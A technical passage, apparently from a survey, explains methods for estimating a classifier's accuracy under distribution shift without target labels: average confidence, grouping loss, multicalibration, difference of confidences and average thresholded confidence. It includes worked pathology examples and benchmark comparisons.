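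To state this in general, let w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x) be the density ratio, which measures how much more common input x is in the target data than in the source data. The target curve is the average of q(x) with weights w(x), and subtracting the source curve gives

c_t(v) − c_s(v) = Cov_s(w(X), q(X) | S = v) / E_s[w(X) | S = v]

Here Cov_s is the covariance over source inputs with confidence v. The curve drops at v if, among inputs with that confidence, those that become more common are the ones the classifier gets right less often. If w is unrelated to q at every confidence level, the curve stays the same, however large the shift is.

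In an extreme case, a classifier with 80% source accuracy gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8. It is fully calibrated on the source data, but its AC estimate is 80% on any target data, which is no better than assuming that accuracy has not changed. A classifier can therefore be fully calibrated on source data even if its confidences don't distinguish easy inputs from hard ones.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study a measure of what calibration misses here, called the grouping loss. For squared error it is the average variance of q(x) among inputs with the same confidence:

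grouping loss = E[Var(q(X) | S)]

The grouping loss is one of three parts of the Brier score, the mean squared difference between S and C. The others are the calibration loss, E[(S − c(S))²], and an irreducible part, E[q(X)(1 − q(X))], which remains even if the confidence is exactly right for every input. For the patches with confidence 0.9, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.01 and the irreducible part is 0.08, so the Brier score is 0.09.

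If the grouping loss on source data is zero, q(x) is the same for all source inputs with the same confidence, so changing how often those inputs occur cannot alter the curve. Zero grouping loss and full calibration together amount to strong calibration. If the grouping loss is positive, some covariate shifts will change the curve, although others may not. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated model that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to everyone in a group made up of two subgroups. Everyone in the first subgroup has cancer, while only 20% of people in the second do. If a clinic sees only people from the second subgroup, the model predicts cancer for all of them with confidence 0.6, and 20% of those predictions are correct.

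Grouping loss is hard to measure because an input usually has only one label, which is not enough to determine q(x). Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound. They sort labeled predictions into confidence bins, use a decision tree to divide each bin into regions where the network's internal representations are similar, and compare accuracy across regions. They fit the regions on one part of the data and measure accuracy on another. They also subtract the differences expected by chance in small regions or because confidences vary slightly within a bin. The method misses differences within a region, so the true grouping loss may be larger.

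They applied this method to 15 networks trained on ImageNet. Most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The networks had little or none on ImageNet's own validation photographs. A language model that assigned topics to questions showed grouping loss on five topics absent from its fine-tuning data, but no sign of it on the five topics in that data.

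Perez-Lebel and colleagues tried recalibrating with isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with a non-decreasing function of it fitted on labeled data. This calibrated one network on ImageNet-R as a whole, but the network remained strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. No function of the confidence alone can fix this, because two predictions with the same confidence always get the same new confidence. On inspection, these groups of images appeared to differ in type of rendition and in realism. If so, AC would be biased again on a collection with more tattoos and fewer paintings, even after recalibration on labeled renditions.

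The low grouping loss on ordinary photographs suggests that a different mix of the same kinds of photograph would not change the curve much. But validation photographs reveal little about how accuracy at a given confidence differs between photographs and tattoos, so a test on source data may miss the differences that matter for the target.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration falls between full and strong calibration. It requires the confidences to be right on average in each of many groups of inputs, which may overlap. Researchers on algorithmic fairness introduced it to prevent a model that is calibrated overall from being systematically wrong about a minority. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) showed in *Universal adaptability* that it also protects against covariate shift.

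They define it for a class H of functions h(x), which can mark membership in a group (1 for members, 0 for others) or give inputs graded weights. Applied to confidence, their condition is that for every h in H

|E_s[h(X) · (C − S)]| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. If h is 1 for every input, this says that the absolute confidence gap on the source data is at most α. If h marks the patches from the old scanner, it says nearly the same of the gap on those patches, scaled by their share of the data.

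The link to shift is that a density ratio is also a function of x. Suppose the ratio w belongs to H. Under covariate shift, weighting source inputs by w turns a source average into a target average, so

E_s[w(X) · (C − S)] = E_t[C − S] = a_t − E_t[S]

The left side has absolute value at most α, and the right side is minus the bias of AC, so the magnitude of the bias is also at most α on every target distribution whose density ratio is in H. The developers need no data from these targets in advance.

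Kim and colleagues note that their condition, often called multiaccuracy, is the weaker of two variants. The stronger variant applies the condition at each confidence level separately and adds up the absolute errors. Białek and colleagues prove that this variant keeps the whole target ECE below α, not just the gap. AC needs only the weaker variant, for the same reason it needs only calibration-in-the-large on a single target.

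The MCBoost algorithm produces such predictions from labeled source data. It uses regression to search H for a function under which the current predictions are biased, corrects that bias, and repeats until it finds no such function. In the scanner example, it would find that the confidences are 10 points too high for the old scanner and 10 points too low for the new one. After the correction, AC would be right at a hospital with either scanner or any mix of the two.

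Kim and colleagues wanted to estimate population averages, such as the share of people with some health outcome, rather than accuracy. The usual method is to reweight labeled source data by an estimated density ratio, which requires fitting a new model for each target population. They call a predictor universally adaptable if averaging its predictions over any target population gives an error at most slightly larger than that of reweighting with the best-fitting ratio from a chosen class. This bounds the error only relative to reweighting, so the error can still be large. *HappyMap* (2023) explains that the estimate is guaranteed to be good if the true density ratio lies in the class. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), multicalibrated predictors have matched reweighting in experiments and often beaten it.

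If the true ratio is not in H, the guarantee weakens gradually. Białek and colleagues show that under the stronger variant the target ECE is at most α plus the average absolute difference, over the source data, between the true ratio and the closest function in H. If that difference is 0.05, the possible bias of AC grows by up to five percentage points. A larger class makes a close match more likely, but Białek and colleagues warn that with high-dimensional inputs a large enough class may be infeasible or require a great deal of computation. For images, a developer would have to guess in advance which differences between hospitals or cameras could matter.

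Białek and colleagues also object that multicalibration may change the predictions of the model being monitored. When estimating accuracy, one can avoid this by adjusting the confidences and keeping the predicted classes. Białek and colleagues prefer to fit a calibration function to each target distribution once its unlabeled data are available.

No choice of H helps with inputs that never occur in the source data, such as patches with a new stain, because the density ratio is undefined there. The guarantee also fails if the probability of a label given the input changes. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the theory to such changes, but the class must then consist of functions of both the input and the label and include the density ratio between the source and target joint distributions, which cannot be checked with unlabeled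 target data.

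## Difference of confidences

The bias of AC equals the confidence gap on the target data, which developers cannot measure without labels. But they can measure the gap on source data, and a classifier that is overconfident there will probably be overconfident elsewhere too. Guillory and colleagues proposed two methods that use this information, both based on the fall in mean confidence from source to target data. DoC-Feat assumes that accuracy falls by the same amount. DoC uses labeled shifted datasets to learn how much accuracy falls for a given fall in confidence.

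### DoC-Feat

Let a_s be the accuracy on labeled source data, and let AC_s and AC_t be the mean confidence on source and target data. The estimate is

DoC-Feat = a_s − (AC_s − AC_t)

Suppose a pathology network has 93% accuracy and 96% mean confidence on source data, and its mean confidence at a new hospital is 86%. Confidence has fallen by 10 points, so DoC-Feat estimates an accuracy of 83%, while AC estimates 86%.

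The source figures have to come from examples the network did not train on. Large networks often classify nearly all their training examples correctly with a confidence near 1, so the gap between confidence and accuracy on those examples is close to zero, even if the network is overconfident on new source data.

Papers that work with error rates add the fall in confidence to the source error, as Zang and colleagues do. Garg and colleagues print the formula with the sign reversed, so a fall in confidence would lower the estimated error. Both papers call the method without regression DoC, while *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) calls it both DoC and DoC-Feat. "DoC" in a table of results therefore often means DoC-Feat.

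### The constant-gap assumption

Rearranging the formula shows what DoC-Feat assumes. Write g_s and g_t for the confidence gaps on source and target data. Then

DoC-Feat = AC_t − (AC_s − a_s) = AC_t − g_s

In the example, the source gap is 3 points, and 86 − 3 = 83. Li and colleagues write the method this way, subtracting the source gap from each confidence before averaging. Since the bias of AC is g_t,

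bias of DoC-Feat = g_t − g_s

DoC-Feat is therefore unbiased exactly when the gap is the same on source and target data, however large it is. If the source gap is zero, DoC-Feat and AC are identical, so choosing a temperature that makes mean confidence equal to accuracy on the source data makes DoC-Feat redundant.

A constant gap is a strong requirement. Even if the calibration curve stays the same and only the mix of confidence levels changes, DoC-Feat is unbiased for every mix only when the classifier is overconfident by the same amount at every level. The earlier classifier with confidences 0.6 and 0.9 fails this condition. Its source gap was zero, so DoC-Feat would have the same errors as AC.

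Subtracting the source gap can also make the estimate worse. Suppose a classifier is overconfident by 6 points on source data.

| Target gap (points) | Bias of AC | Bias of DoC-Feat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | +10 | +4 |
| 3 | +3 | −3 |
| 1 | +1 | −5 |
| −2 | −2 | −8 |

DoC-Feat has a larger bias than AC if the target gap has the opposite sign to the source gap or is less than half its size. This is unlikely for a classifier that is overconfident on source data, because shift usually increases overconfidence, but it is more likely for an underconfident one. For example, if the gap is −3 points on source data and +2 on target data, AC overestimates accuracy by 2 points and DoC-Feat by 5.

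Measuring the source gap also adds random error. The measured gap is the mean of S − C over the labeled source examples, and for a calibrated classifier each term has variance E[S(1 − S)]. With the confidence levels of the earlier 500-patch example, this variance is about 0.15, so a gap measured on 1,000 labeled patches has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. If the true source gap is much smaller than that, the correction mostly adds noise.

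Garg and colleagues compared AC and DoC-Feat before and after temperature scaling on source data. The table gives the MAE in percentage points for some of their tests.

| Target data | AC | DoC-Feat | AC, scaled | DoC-Feat, scaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet: new photographs and drawings | 18.1 | 8.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10: corruptions | 16.5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| WILDS: satellite images from later years | 33.5 | 5.9 | 12.8 | 4.5 |
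| WILDS: product reviews by new reviewers | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| WILDS: microscope images of cells | 7.9 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| BREEDS Living-17: unseen subgroups | 35.7 | 31.7 | 26.1 | 25.7 |

Without scaling, DoC-Feat did better than AC in every row, and the difference was largest for the satellite images. The two estimates always differ by exactly the source gap, so the gap for those images must have averaged at least 27 points in size. After scaling, the source gap is usually small and the two methods have similar errors. AC did better on the cell images, which would happen if scaling left the network slightly underconfident on source data.

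The satellite images are again the exception after scaling. AC's error had a standard deviation of 12.1 points over four training runs, compared with 0.8 for DoC-Feat, so scaling apparently failed in some runs. With another network architecture, the errors after scaling were 5.0 points for AC and 3.5 for DoC-Feat. DoC-Feat offers some protection against poor calibration because it removes any remaining source gap.

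Apart from sampling error, the MAE of DoC-Feat is the average absolute change in the confidence gap. Based on the scaled figures, the gap changed on average by about 2 points for product reviews by new reviewers and about 26 points for animals from subgroups absent from training.

Li and colleagues relax the assumption by giving each class its own correction, because networks trained on imbalanced medical data tend to have different confidence errors on rare and common classes. Suppose a network is overconfident by 10 points when it predicts "tumor" and by 2 points when it predicts "healthy". If it makes each prediction half the time on source data, its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 6 points. At a hospital where it predicts "tumor" only 20% of the time, the gap is 3.6 points if its overconfidence on each class stays the same. DoC-Feat would still subtract 6 points and underestimate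 accuracy by 2.4 points, while separate corrections for the two predicted classes would estimate it correctly.

### Fitting a regression

If the gap grows as confidence falls, a developer can try to learn how fast it grows. DoC does this in four steps:

1. Collect several labeled datasets with different shifts. The cheapest way is to corrupt labeled source images, since a blurred picture of a dog keeps the label "dog".
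2. For each dataset, compute the fall in mean confidence and the drop in accuracy relative to the source data.
3. Fit a line, drop = α + β · fall, that minimizes the squared error.
4. Measure the fall in mean confidence on the target data, use the line to predict the drop in accuracy, and subtract it from source accuracy.

Suppose the developers of the pathology network make four corrupted copies of their source patches. On the original patches, the network's accuracy is 93% and its mean confidence is 96%.

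| Corrupted copy | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Fall in confidence (points) | Drop in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 92% | 87% | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 8 | 14 |
| 3 | 84% | 75% | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | 80% | 67% | 16 | 26 |

The best-fitting line has α = 0 and β = 1.6. At the new hospital, mean confidence has fallen by 10 points, so DoC predicts a 16-point drop in accuracy, to 77%. This is 6 points below the DoC-Feat estimate, which corresponds to a line with α = 0 and β = 1.

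For a given classifier, source accuracy and source mean confidence are fixed, so the same regression line also converts mean confidence into accuracy. Moreo therefore describes the regression as a learned correction from mean confidence to accuracy under shift.

The drop in accuracy equals the fall in confidence plus the growth of the gap. The assumption behind DoC is therefore

g_t − g_s = α + (β − 1) · (AC_s − AC_t)

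In the example, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows by 0.6 points for every point that confidence falls. It rises from 3 points on the source data to 9 at the new hospital, where average confidence is 86%, so the estimated accuracy is 86 − 9 = 77%. The gap no longer has to be constant, but the method assumes that it grows at the same rate on the target data as on the datasets used for fitting.

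The slope can also be below 1. For the classifier with confidences 0.6 and 0.9, a regression on datasets with various mixes of the two levels would give β = 1/3 and predict the accuracy of any other mix exactly. More generally, DoC can correct for a calibration curve that is a straight line other than the diagonal, as long as the curve stays the same.

### Classes missing from the target data

Some target datasets contain only a subset of the classes the classifier was trained on. ImageNet-R has 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a collection of video frames, covers only 30. A source accuracy averaged over all 1,000 classes is then the wrong starting point, because the shared classes may be easier or harder than the rest.

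Guillory and colleagues compute source accuracy and source mean confidence only on source images from classes that the source and target share. For both source and target images, they define confidence as the largest softmax probability among these shared classes. If a network gives an image a probability of 0.5 for a class missing from the target, and its highest probability for a shared class is 0.3, the confidence is 0.3. This definition lowers some confidences, so using it only for target images would exaggerate the measured fall in confidence.

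This requires knowing which classes can occur in the target data, though not the class of each image. That is easy for a benchmark, but a hospital may not know which rare diseases none of its patients have.

### The ImageNet study

Guillory and colleagues tested both methods on the same 12 ImageNet networks as AC, from the early AlexNet to much deeper and more accurate ones. They fitted a separate regression for each network on 11 kinds of corruption (noise, weather effects and digital damage), then tested the regressions on three groups of data: six natural shifts (three versions of ImageNet-V2, video frames, drawings and artistic renditions), eight other corruptions, and ImageNet-A.

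As alternatives, they fitted the same kind of regression on other measures of the distance between source and target images, computed from the activations of the network's second-to-last layer. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), in the form they used, is the distance between the mean activations of the two datasets. The Fréchet distance also compares how the activations vary and correlate. A domain discriminator is a classifier trained to distinguish source images from target images, and its success rate serves as the distance. The table gives the MAE in percentage points, averaged over the networks.

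| Method | Natural shifts | Held-out corruptions | ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assuming unchanged accuracy | 23 | 33 | 87 |
| AC | 9.2 | 7.6 | 47.6 |
| DoC-Feat | 7.2 | 4.3 | 47.4 |
| DoC | 5.0 | 3.9 | 38.9 |
| Regression on Fréchet distance | 11.3 | 3.8 | 71.3 |
| Regression on MMD | 10.4 | 4.9 | 73.8 |
| Regression on discriminator success | 20.7 | 4.2 | 94.0 |

On natural shifts, DoC's error was 46% lower than AC's. About half of this improvement came from subtracting the source gap, which requires only labeled source data, and the rest came from the regression. A variant that uses softmax entropy instead of confidence had an error of 7.5 points.

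All the regressions did well on the held-out corruptions, where the Fréchet distance was as good as DoC. Guillory and colleagues point out that a study limited to corruptions would have missed how much worse the other distances did on natural shifts.

A measure can correlate strongly with the drop in accuracy and still predict it poorly. Across the natural shifts, the discriminator's success rate correlated with the drop more strongly than the Fréchet distance or MMD did, yet it gave the worst predictions because the regression used a line fitted to corruptions. A line fitted to the natural shifts would have predicted much better. DoC also depends on a fitted line, but it predicted more accurately in this study because its line carried over better from corruptions to natural shifts.

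DoC roughly halved AC's error on each natural dataset, but it was still less accurate on drawings and artistic renditions than AC was on ordinary photographs and video frames. The confidence-based estimates, including DoC's, were too optimistic for nearly all combinations of network and natural shift, and their errors tended to grow with the true drop in accuracy.

Guillory and colleagues also compared DoC with ensembles, which combine several networks and whose confidence earlier research had found comparatively reliable under shift. DoC predicted the accuracy of a single 101-layer network better than AC predicted the accuracy of a five-network ensemble. Applying DoC to the ensemble improved the accuracy predictions further.

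### Dependence on the fitting data

The regression works only if accuracy falls with confidence in a similar way on the fitting datasets and the target data. In one of several tests of this on ImageNet, Guillory and colleagues fitted DoC on the eight other corruptions instead of the original 11. Its error on natural shifts rose from 5.0 to 6.6 points, only slightly better than DoC-Feat's.

When the regression was fitted on natural shifts and tested on corruptions, it increased the error. DoC had an error of 7.0 points on one group of corruptions and 9.6 on the other, compared with 5.8 and 4.3 for DoC-Feat. On the second group, DoC was even worse than AC. When the regression was fitted on corruptions, replacing the straight line with a small neural network did not change the overall pattern.

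Even among corruptions, the fitted line did not always generalize. DoC was less accurate than AC on two of the eight held-out corruptions, defocus blur and Gaussian blur. The absence of blur from the 11 corruptions used for fitting does not fully explain this, because DoC was more accurate than AC on motion, glass and zoom blur. Guillory and colleagues leave the cause open.

DoC improved on AC much less for networks trained with synthetic alterations than for the others. One such training method, AugMix, mixes several randomly altered versions of each image to make a network more robust. For the network trained with both AugMix and a similar method, DeepAugment, DoC did worse than AC on natural shifts. These networks had learned to cope with corruptions, so their behavior on corrupted images poorly predicted their behavior on drawings or new photographs. The network trained with both methods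 lost 20 points of accuracy on corruptions and 20 on natural shifts, while a standard 50-layer network lost 37 on corruptions and 25 on natural shifts.

On ImageNet-A, none of the methods gave a useful estimate. DoC-Feat was barely better than AC because the source gap on the shared classes was close to zero, while the target gap was nearly 50 points. DoC's error fell from 38.9 points when fitted on corruptions to 29.3 when fitted on natural shifts, but an error of that size could still make a nearly useless network appear moderately accurate. One discriminator-based regression had an average error of 111 points, which is possible only because a fitted line can give accuracies below 0% or above 100%.

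Garg and colleagues tested the regression on a harder transfer problem with BREEDS, whose Living-17 dataset has 17 broad classes of living things. They fitted DoC on new and corrupted images of the subgroups the network had trained on, then tested it on new and corrupted images of subgroups the network had never seen. They fitted the line with a median-based method to limit the influence of a few unusual datasets. They compared DoC with average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts the target inputs whose confidence exceeds a threshold and needs no labeled shifted data. The table gives the MAE in percentage points on the unseen subgroups for Living-17 and the three other BREEDS datasets.

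| Dataset | DoC-Feat | DoC | ATC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Living-17 | 24.4 | 13.3 | 10.2 |
| Nonliving-26 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| Entity-13 | 22.2 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Entity-30 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 10.2 |

The regression reduced the error by 39% to 61%, even though it was fitted only on familiar subgroups. But the remaining errors were 9 to 18 points, and ATC, using less labeled data, did better on three of the four datasets. Garg and colleagues found that the relation between estimated and true accuracy differed substantially between familiar and unseen subgroups. A line fitted on the familiar ones could therefore correct only part of the error.

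They conclude that choosing suitable fitting data requires knowing a lot about the shift in advance. Kivimäki and colleagues add that creating several shifted datasets may be infeasible in many applications. It is easier for images, because blur and noise leave the label unchanged. For a model that predicts heart disease from age and blood pressure, adding 20 years to a patient's age could change the correct label, so the developers could not assume the old one still applied. They could instead use labeled data from several other hospitals, if they had it, but that data would also show directly how much the model's accuracy varies between hospitals.

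## Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which doesn't require labeled shifted data. It counts confident predictions instead of averaging confidences. On image benchmarks it has been much more accurate than AC or DoC-Feat, but it can be wrong even when AC is exactly right.

### The algorithm

ATC has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on labeled source examples that it did not train on, and measure its error rate.
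2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of these examples with confidence below t equals the error rate.
3. Run the classifier on the unlabeled target inputs. The estimated accuracy is the share of them with confidence above t.

In symbols, with a_s for source accuracy and S for confidence,

P_s(S < t) = 1 − a_s and ATC = P_t(S > t)

Suppose the pathology network classifies ten held-out source patches with confidences 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.72 and 0.60, and gets eight right. The error rate is 20%, so two patches must fall below the threshold, which can be any value between 0.72 and 0.81, such as 0.75. The five patches from the new hospital in the earlier example had confidences 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Three of these exceed 0.75, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%, whereas AC gave 79%.

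The threshold is a quantile of the source confidences, and the labels affect it only through the source accuracy. The threshold would therefore be the same if the network had got a different two source patches wrong.

The ATC estimate depends only on how the inputs rank by confidence. Applying an increasing function to every confidence also shifts the threshold, so the same inputs stay above it. In a two-class problem, temperature scaling is such a function, so it has no effect on ATC. With more classes, it can change the ranking and therefore the estimate. The score need not be a probability, as long as it tends to be higher for correct predictions. Garg and colleagues also use negative entropy, which uses the probabilities of all classes.

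### Balancing two kinds of mistake

ATC is unbiased if and only if the share of target inputs below the threshold equals the target error rate. To see what this involves, think of the threshold as a rule that marks each prediction above it as correct and each prediction below it as wrong. The rule makes two kinds of mistake, and they push the estimate in opposite directions:

bias of ATC = P_t(wrong and above t) − P_t(correct and below t)

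The two terms are equal on the source data because step 2 sets t so that they are. Garg and colleagues expect ATC to work when the terms remain equal on the target data. This can happen even if the rule is quite bad at identifying individual errors, as long as its mistakes balance.

Full calibration on the target data does not guarantee this balance. For example, a classifier might have confidence spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.0 on easy inputs and between 0.5 and 0.9 on hard ones. It is fully calibrated on the source data, where 80% of inputs are easy. It classifies 95% of the easy inputs and 70% of the hard ones correctly, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. The least confident tenth of the inputs is the less confident half of the hard ones, so the threshold is 0.7.

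| Data | True accuracy | AC | ATC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source: 20% hard | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Target: 50% hard, still fully calibrated | 82.5% | 82.5% | 75% |
| Target: 50% hard, accuracy on hard inputs falls to 50% | 72.5% | 82.5% | 75% |

In the calibrated target data, a quarter of the inputs have confidence below 0.7, and ATC counts all of them as errors. The classifier gets 60% of them right, which is 15% of all inputs. ATC counts every input with confidence above 0.7 as correct, but the classifier gets some of these wrong, which is 7.5% of all inputs. ATC's accuracy estimate is therefore 7.5 points too low. On the source data both shares were 6%, so the two kinds of mistake cancelled out.

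When the accuracy on hard inputs falls to 50%, the confidences stay the same, so neither estimate changes. Now 15% of all inputs are misclassified but above the threshold, and 12.5% are correctly classified but below it, so ATC is 2.5 points too high. AC is 10 points too high.

In this example, every extra ten percentage points of hard inputs lower AC by 2.5 points and ATC by 5. ATC thus behaves like a DoC regression with a slope of 2, although it is not fitted to shifted data. If the classifier stays calibrated, ATC falls too far. If the classifier becomes overconfident, accuracy falls faster than confidence, and ATC's larger drop can be closer to the truth. With half the inputs hard, ATC is exact when accuracy on the hard inputs is 55%, and it is closer than AC whenever that accuracy is below 62.5%. This may explain why ATC does well on neural networks, which tend to become overconfident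 under shift.

ATC reacts strongly because it replaces each confidence with 0 or 1, as Li and colleagues describe it. It treats a prediction just below the threshold as certainly wrong, although a calibrated two-class model is right at least half the time at any confidence level. ATC can also react too weakly, because changes in confidence that don't cross the threshold have no effect. If the classifier were calibrated and its confidences on the target inputs were spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, all above the threshold, its accuracy would be 80% but ATC would estimate 100%. Calibration therefore doesn't determine the size or direction of ATC's error.

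ATC estimates 100% accuracy on the easy inputs, which is 5 points too high, and 50% on the hard inputs, which is 20 points too low. These errors cancel only when there are four easy inputs for every hard one. ATC would be exact at every mix only if the share of inputs below the threshold equaled the error rate within each group.

### A shift for which ATC is consistent

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a simple two-class problem where this holds. The classifier sees two features, u and v. The sign of u determines the class, and the size of u is evenly spread between two fixed positive limits. The feature v is either +1 or −1. It is spurious, meaning that it usually agrees with the class in the source data but has no reliable connection with it. In pathology, v could be a mark that one laboratory leaves on most of its tumor slides. In the target data, v may agree with the class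 more often, less often or never, but nothing else changes.

The classifier computes a logit w₁u + w₂v and predicts the class from its sign. A classifier that used only u would make no mistakes, but training on a finite sample typically gives v some weight. The theorem covers every classifier of this form with w₁ > 0. With a threshold fitted on source data, ATC converges to the true target accuracy as the source sample grows, regardless of how often v agrees with the class in the target data.

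An example with invented numbers makes the proof easy to follow. In it, the size of u lies between 1 and 5, the logit is u + 2v, and v is misleading for 10% of source patches. The example needs only tumor patches, for which u is positive, because healthy patches are their mirror image.

1. If v agrees with the class, the logit is u + 2, which lies between 3 and 7. The classifier is always right.
2. If v is misleading, the logit is u − 2, which lies between −1 and 3. The classifier is wrong when u is below 2, which is the case for a quarter of these patches.
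3. The source error rate is therefore a quarter of 10%, or 2.5%, and the threshold has to leave the least confident 2.5% of patches below it. Confidence grows with the distance of the logit from zero. Where v agrees with the class, that distance is at least 3, so the least confident patches are all ones where v is misleading. The threshold falls at a distance of 0.5, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.62.
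4. Below the threshold are now a quarter of the patches with a misleading v and none of the others. These are exactly the two groups' error rates, so the match survives any change in the proportion of the groups.

If v is misleading for half of the target patches, the error rate and the share of patches below the threshold both rise to 12.5%, but only half of the patches below the threshold are misclassified. The argument does not depend on calibration. Doubling both weights would raise every confidence, and therefore AC, but would leave the ranking, and therefore ATC, unchanged.

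For finite samples the theorem gives a bound. If v agrees with the class in a share p of n source examples and has a positive weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error of ATC is at most

√( log(8/δ) / (n(1 − p)) )

provided n is large enough. With 10,000 source examples and p = 0.9, the bound is about 7 percentage points at 95% probability. The quantity n(1 − p) is the expected number of source examples with a misleading v, here 1,000. Only these examples help to place the threshold, so a large source dataset can still leave it uncertain if the group that causes the errors is rare.

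The guarantee fails if the distribution changes within the groups. Garg and colleagues show that ATC can overestimate accuracy when the range of u shrinks. In the numerical example, if the size of u lies between 1 and 2 in the target data, the classifier misclassifies every patch with a misleading v, but only half of those patches fall below the threshold. If half of all patches have a misleading v, accuracy is 50% and ATC gives 75%. ATC's estimate would still be correct after a milder narrowing to between 1 and 3, because half of the patches with a misleading v would be misclassified and half would fall below the threshold.

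This failure occurs under pure covariate shift, since the sign of u still determines the class and every target input could have occurred in the source data. Zang and colleagues write that AC and ATC both require covariate shift, but covariate shift alone is not enough for ATC. A user would also need to know that the two kinds of mistake still balance, and checking this requires target labels.

### Results on benchmarks

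The main evidence for ATC comes from experiments by Garg and colleagues, who tested it on image and text classifiers using the same threshold for every shift. The table gives the MAE in percentage points, averaged over four training runs, after temperature scaling on source data. ATC uses negative entropy as its score.

| Target data | AC | DoC-Feat | ATC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet: new photographs and drawings | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
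| CIFAR-10: corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| WILDS: satellite images from later years | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| WILDS: product reviews by new reviewers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| WILDS: microscope images of cells | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| WILDS: online comments mentioning particular groups | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| BREEDS Entity-13: unseen subgroups | 21.6 | 21.2 | 6.6 |
| BREEDS Entity-30: unseen subgroups | 26.3 | 25.4 | 10.6 |
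| BREEDS Living-17: unseen subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| BREEDS Nonliving-26: unseen subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC had the lowest error in every row. It would still have had the lowest error with confidence as the score, although its error in the first row would have been 2.2 points. The figure of 0.8 comes from only four target datasets, three of which are versions of ImageNet-V2. The CIFAR-10 result covers 95 datasets, made with 19 corruptions at five severities. On CIFAR-10, ATC was also more accurate than a method that trains a second network and estimates error as the rate at which the two networks disagree. That method was off by 6.6 points.

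Temperature scaling helped ATC in most tests with more than two classes, but on ImageNet's corruptions it raised the error of the entropy version from 2.6 to 4.9 points. ATC depends on how inputs are ranked, and better calibration on source data does not necessarily improve that ranking.

Another comparison in the same experiments supports the explanation that ATC benefits from overconfidence. Garg and colleagues tested a version of AC that replaces each confidence with the source accuracy in its bin, so any large error must come from a change in the calibration curve. Its error was 10.2 points on CIFAR-10's corruptions and between 22 and 32 points on the unseen subgroups, so the curve must have changed a lot in the tests where ATC improved most on AC. The error was only 2.3 points on the product reviews, where ATC's advantage was small. The cell images fit the explanation less well, since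 the error was 5.7 points but ATC had hardly any advantage.

ATC's errors on unseen subgroups, about 7 to 18 points, are too large for many purposes. On new and corrupted images of familiar subgroups, its errors were between 4 and 10 points for the same four datasets. Accuracy on unfamiliar subgroups is hard to estimate with any threshold if the network is confident about them. When the network confidently classifies an unfamiliar breed of dog as a cat, the prediction lies above the threshold and ATC counts it as correct.

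Li and colleagues compared the methods on 197 shifts, using networks they had trained on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on photographs of skin lesions. ATC's mean error was 4.4 points, compared with 7.3 for AC with a temperature that matches confidence to accuracy, and 10.4 for DoC-Feat. Using a separate threshold for each predicted class reduced ATC's error to 3.5. Of the shifts, 190 were synthetic corruptions. The other seven were skin-lesion collections from other institutions, which count for a third of the average because the three tasks have equal weight.

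*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) examined whether several recent estimators give estimates that are too high or too low, which an average error does not show. On a wide range of image benchmarks, these methods, including ATC, usually overestimated accuracy, and by more as the true accuracy fell. ATC's strong reaction to falling confidence therefore offsets only part of the classifier's overconfidence, as in the last row of the worked example. The estimates are least reliable under large shifts, when a hospital would most need to know that its classifier is failing.

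How closely ATC follows accuracy also depends on the network. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) measured how linearly each of twelve label-free measures relates to accuracy over many test sets, using R², which is 1 for a perfect line and 0 for no linear relation. On ImageNet-C, ATC's R² was between 0.96 and 0.98 for four networks but only 0.41 for ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt reached 0.98 on a different set of corruptions that take the depth of a scene into account, so the poor result came from the combination of network and shift. R² is also a lenient measure of how well ATC estimates accuracy, because an estimate that is always ten points too high can have an R² of 1.

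Deng and colleagues also used ATC to rank different classifiers on the same unlabeled test set. A rank correlation of 1 means that ATC puts the classifiers in the same order as their true performance does. The correlation was 0.99 on ImageNet-V2 but only 0.11 for 45 networks on the tumor patches from the new hospital in WILDS, so ATC would have been nearly useless for choosing between those networks.

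Newer methods have improved on ATC's average error, sometimes by keeping its threshold and changing the score. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), for example, combines the classifier's class probabilities with those of a large model trained on images and text, scores each input by how well the classifier agrees with the combination, and then applies a threshold to the scores. This method's average error over 18 test settings was 6.5 points, lower than ATC's with either of the original scores. A method that puts a threshold on transport costs came second, with 6.7 points.

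### Simulations with calibrated scores

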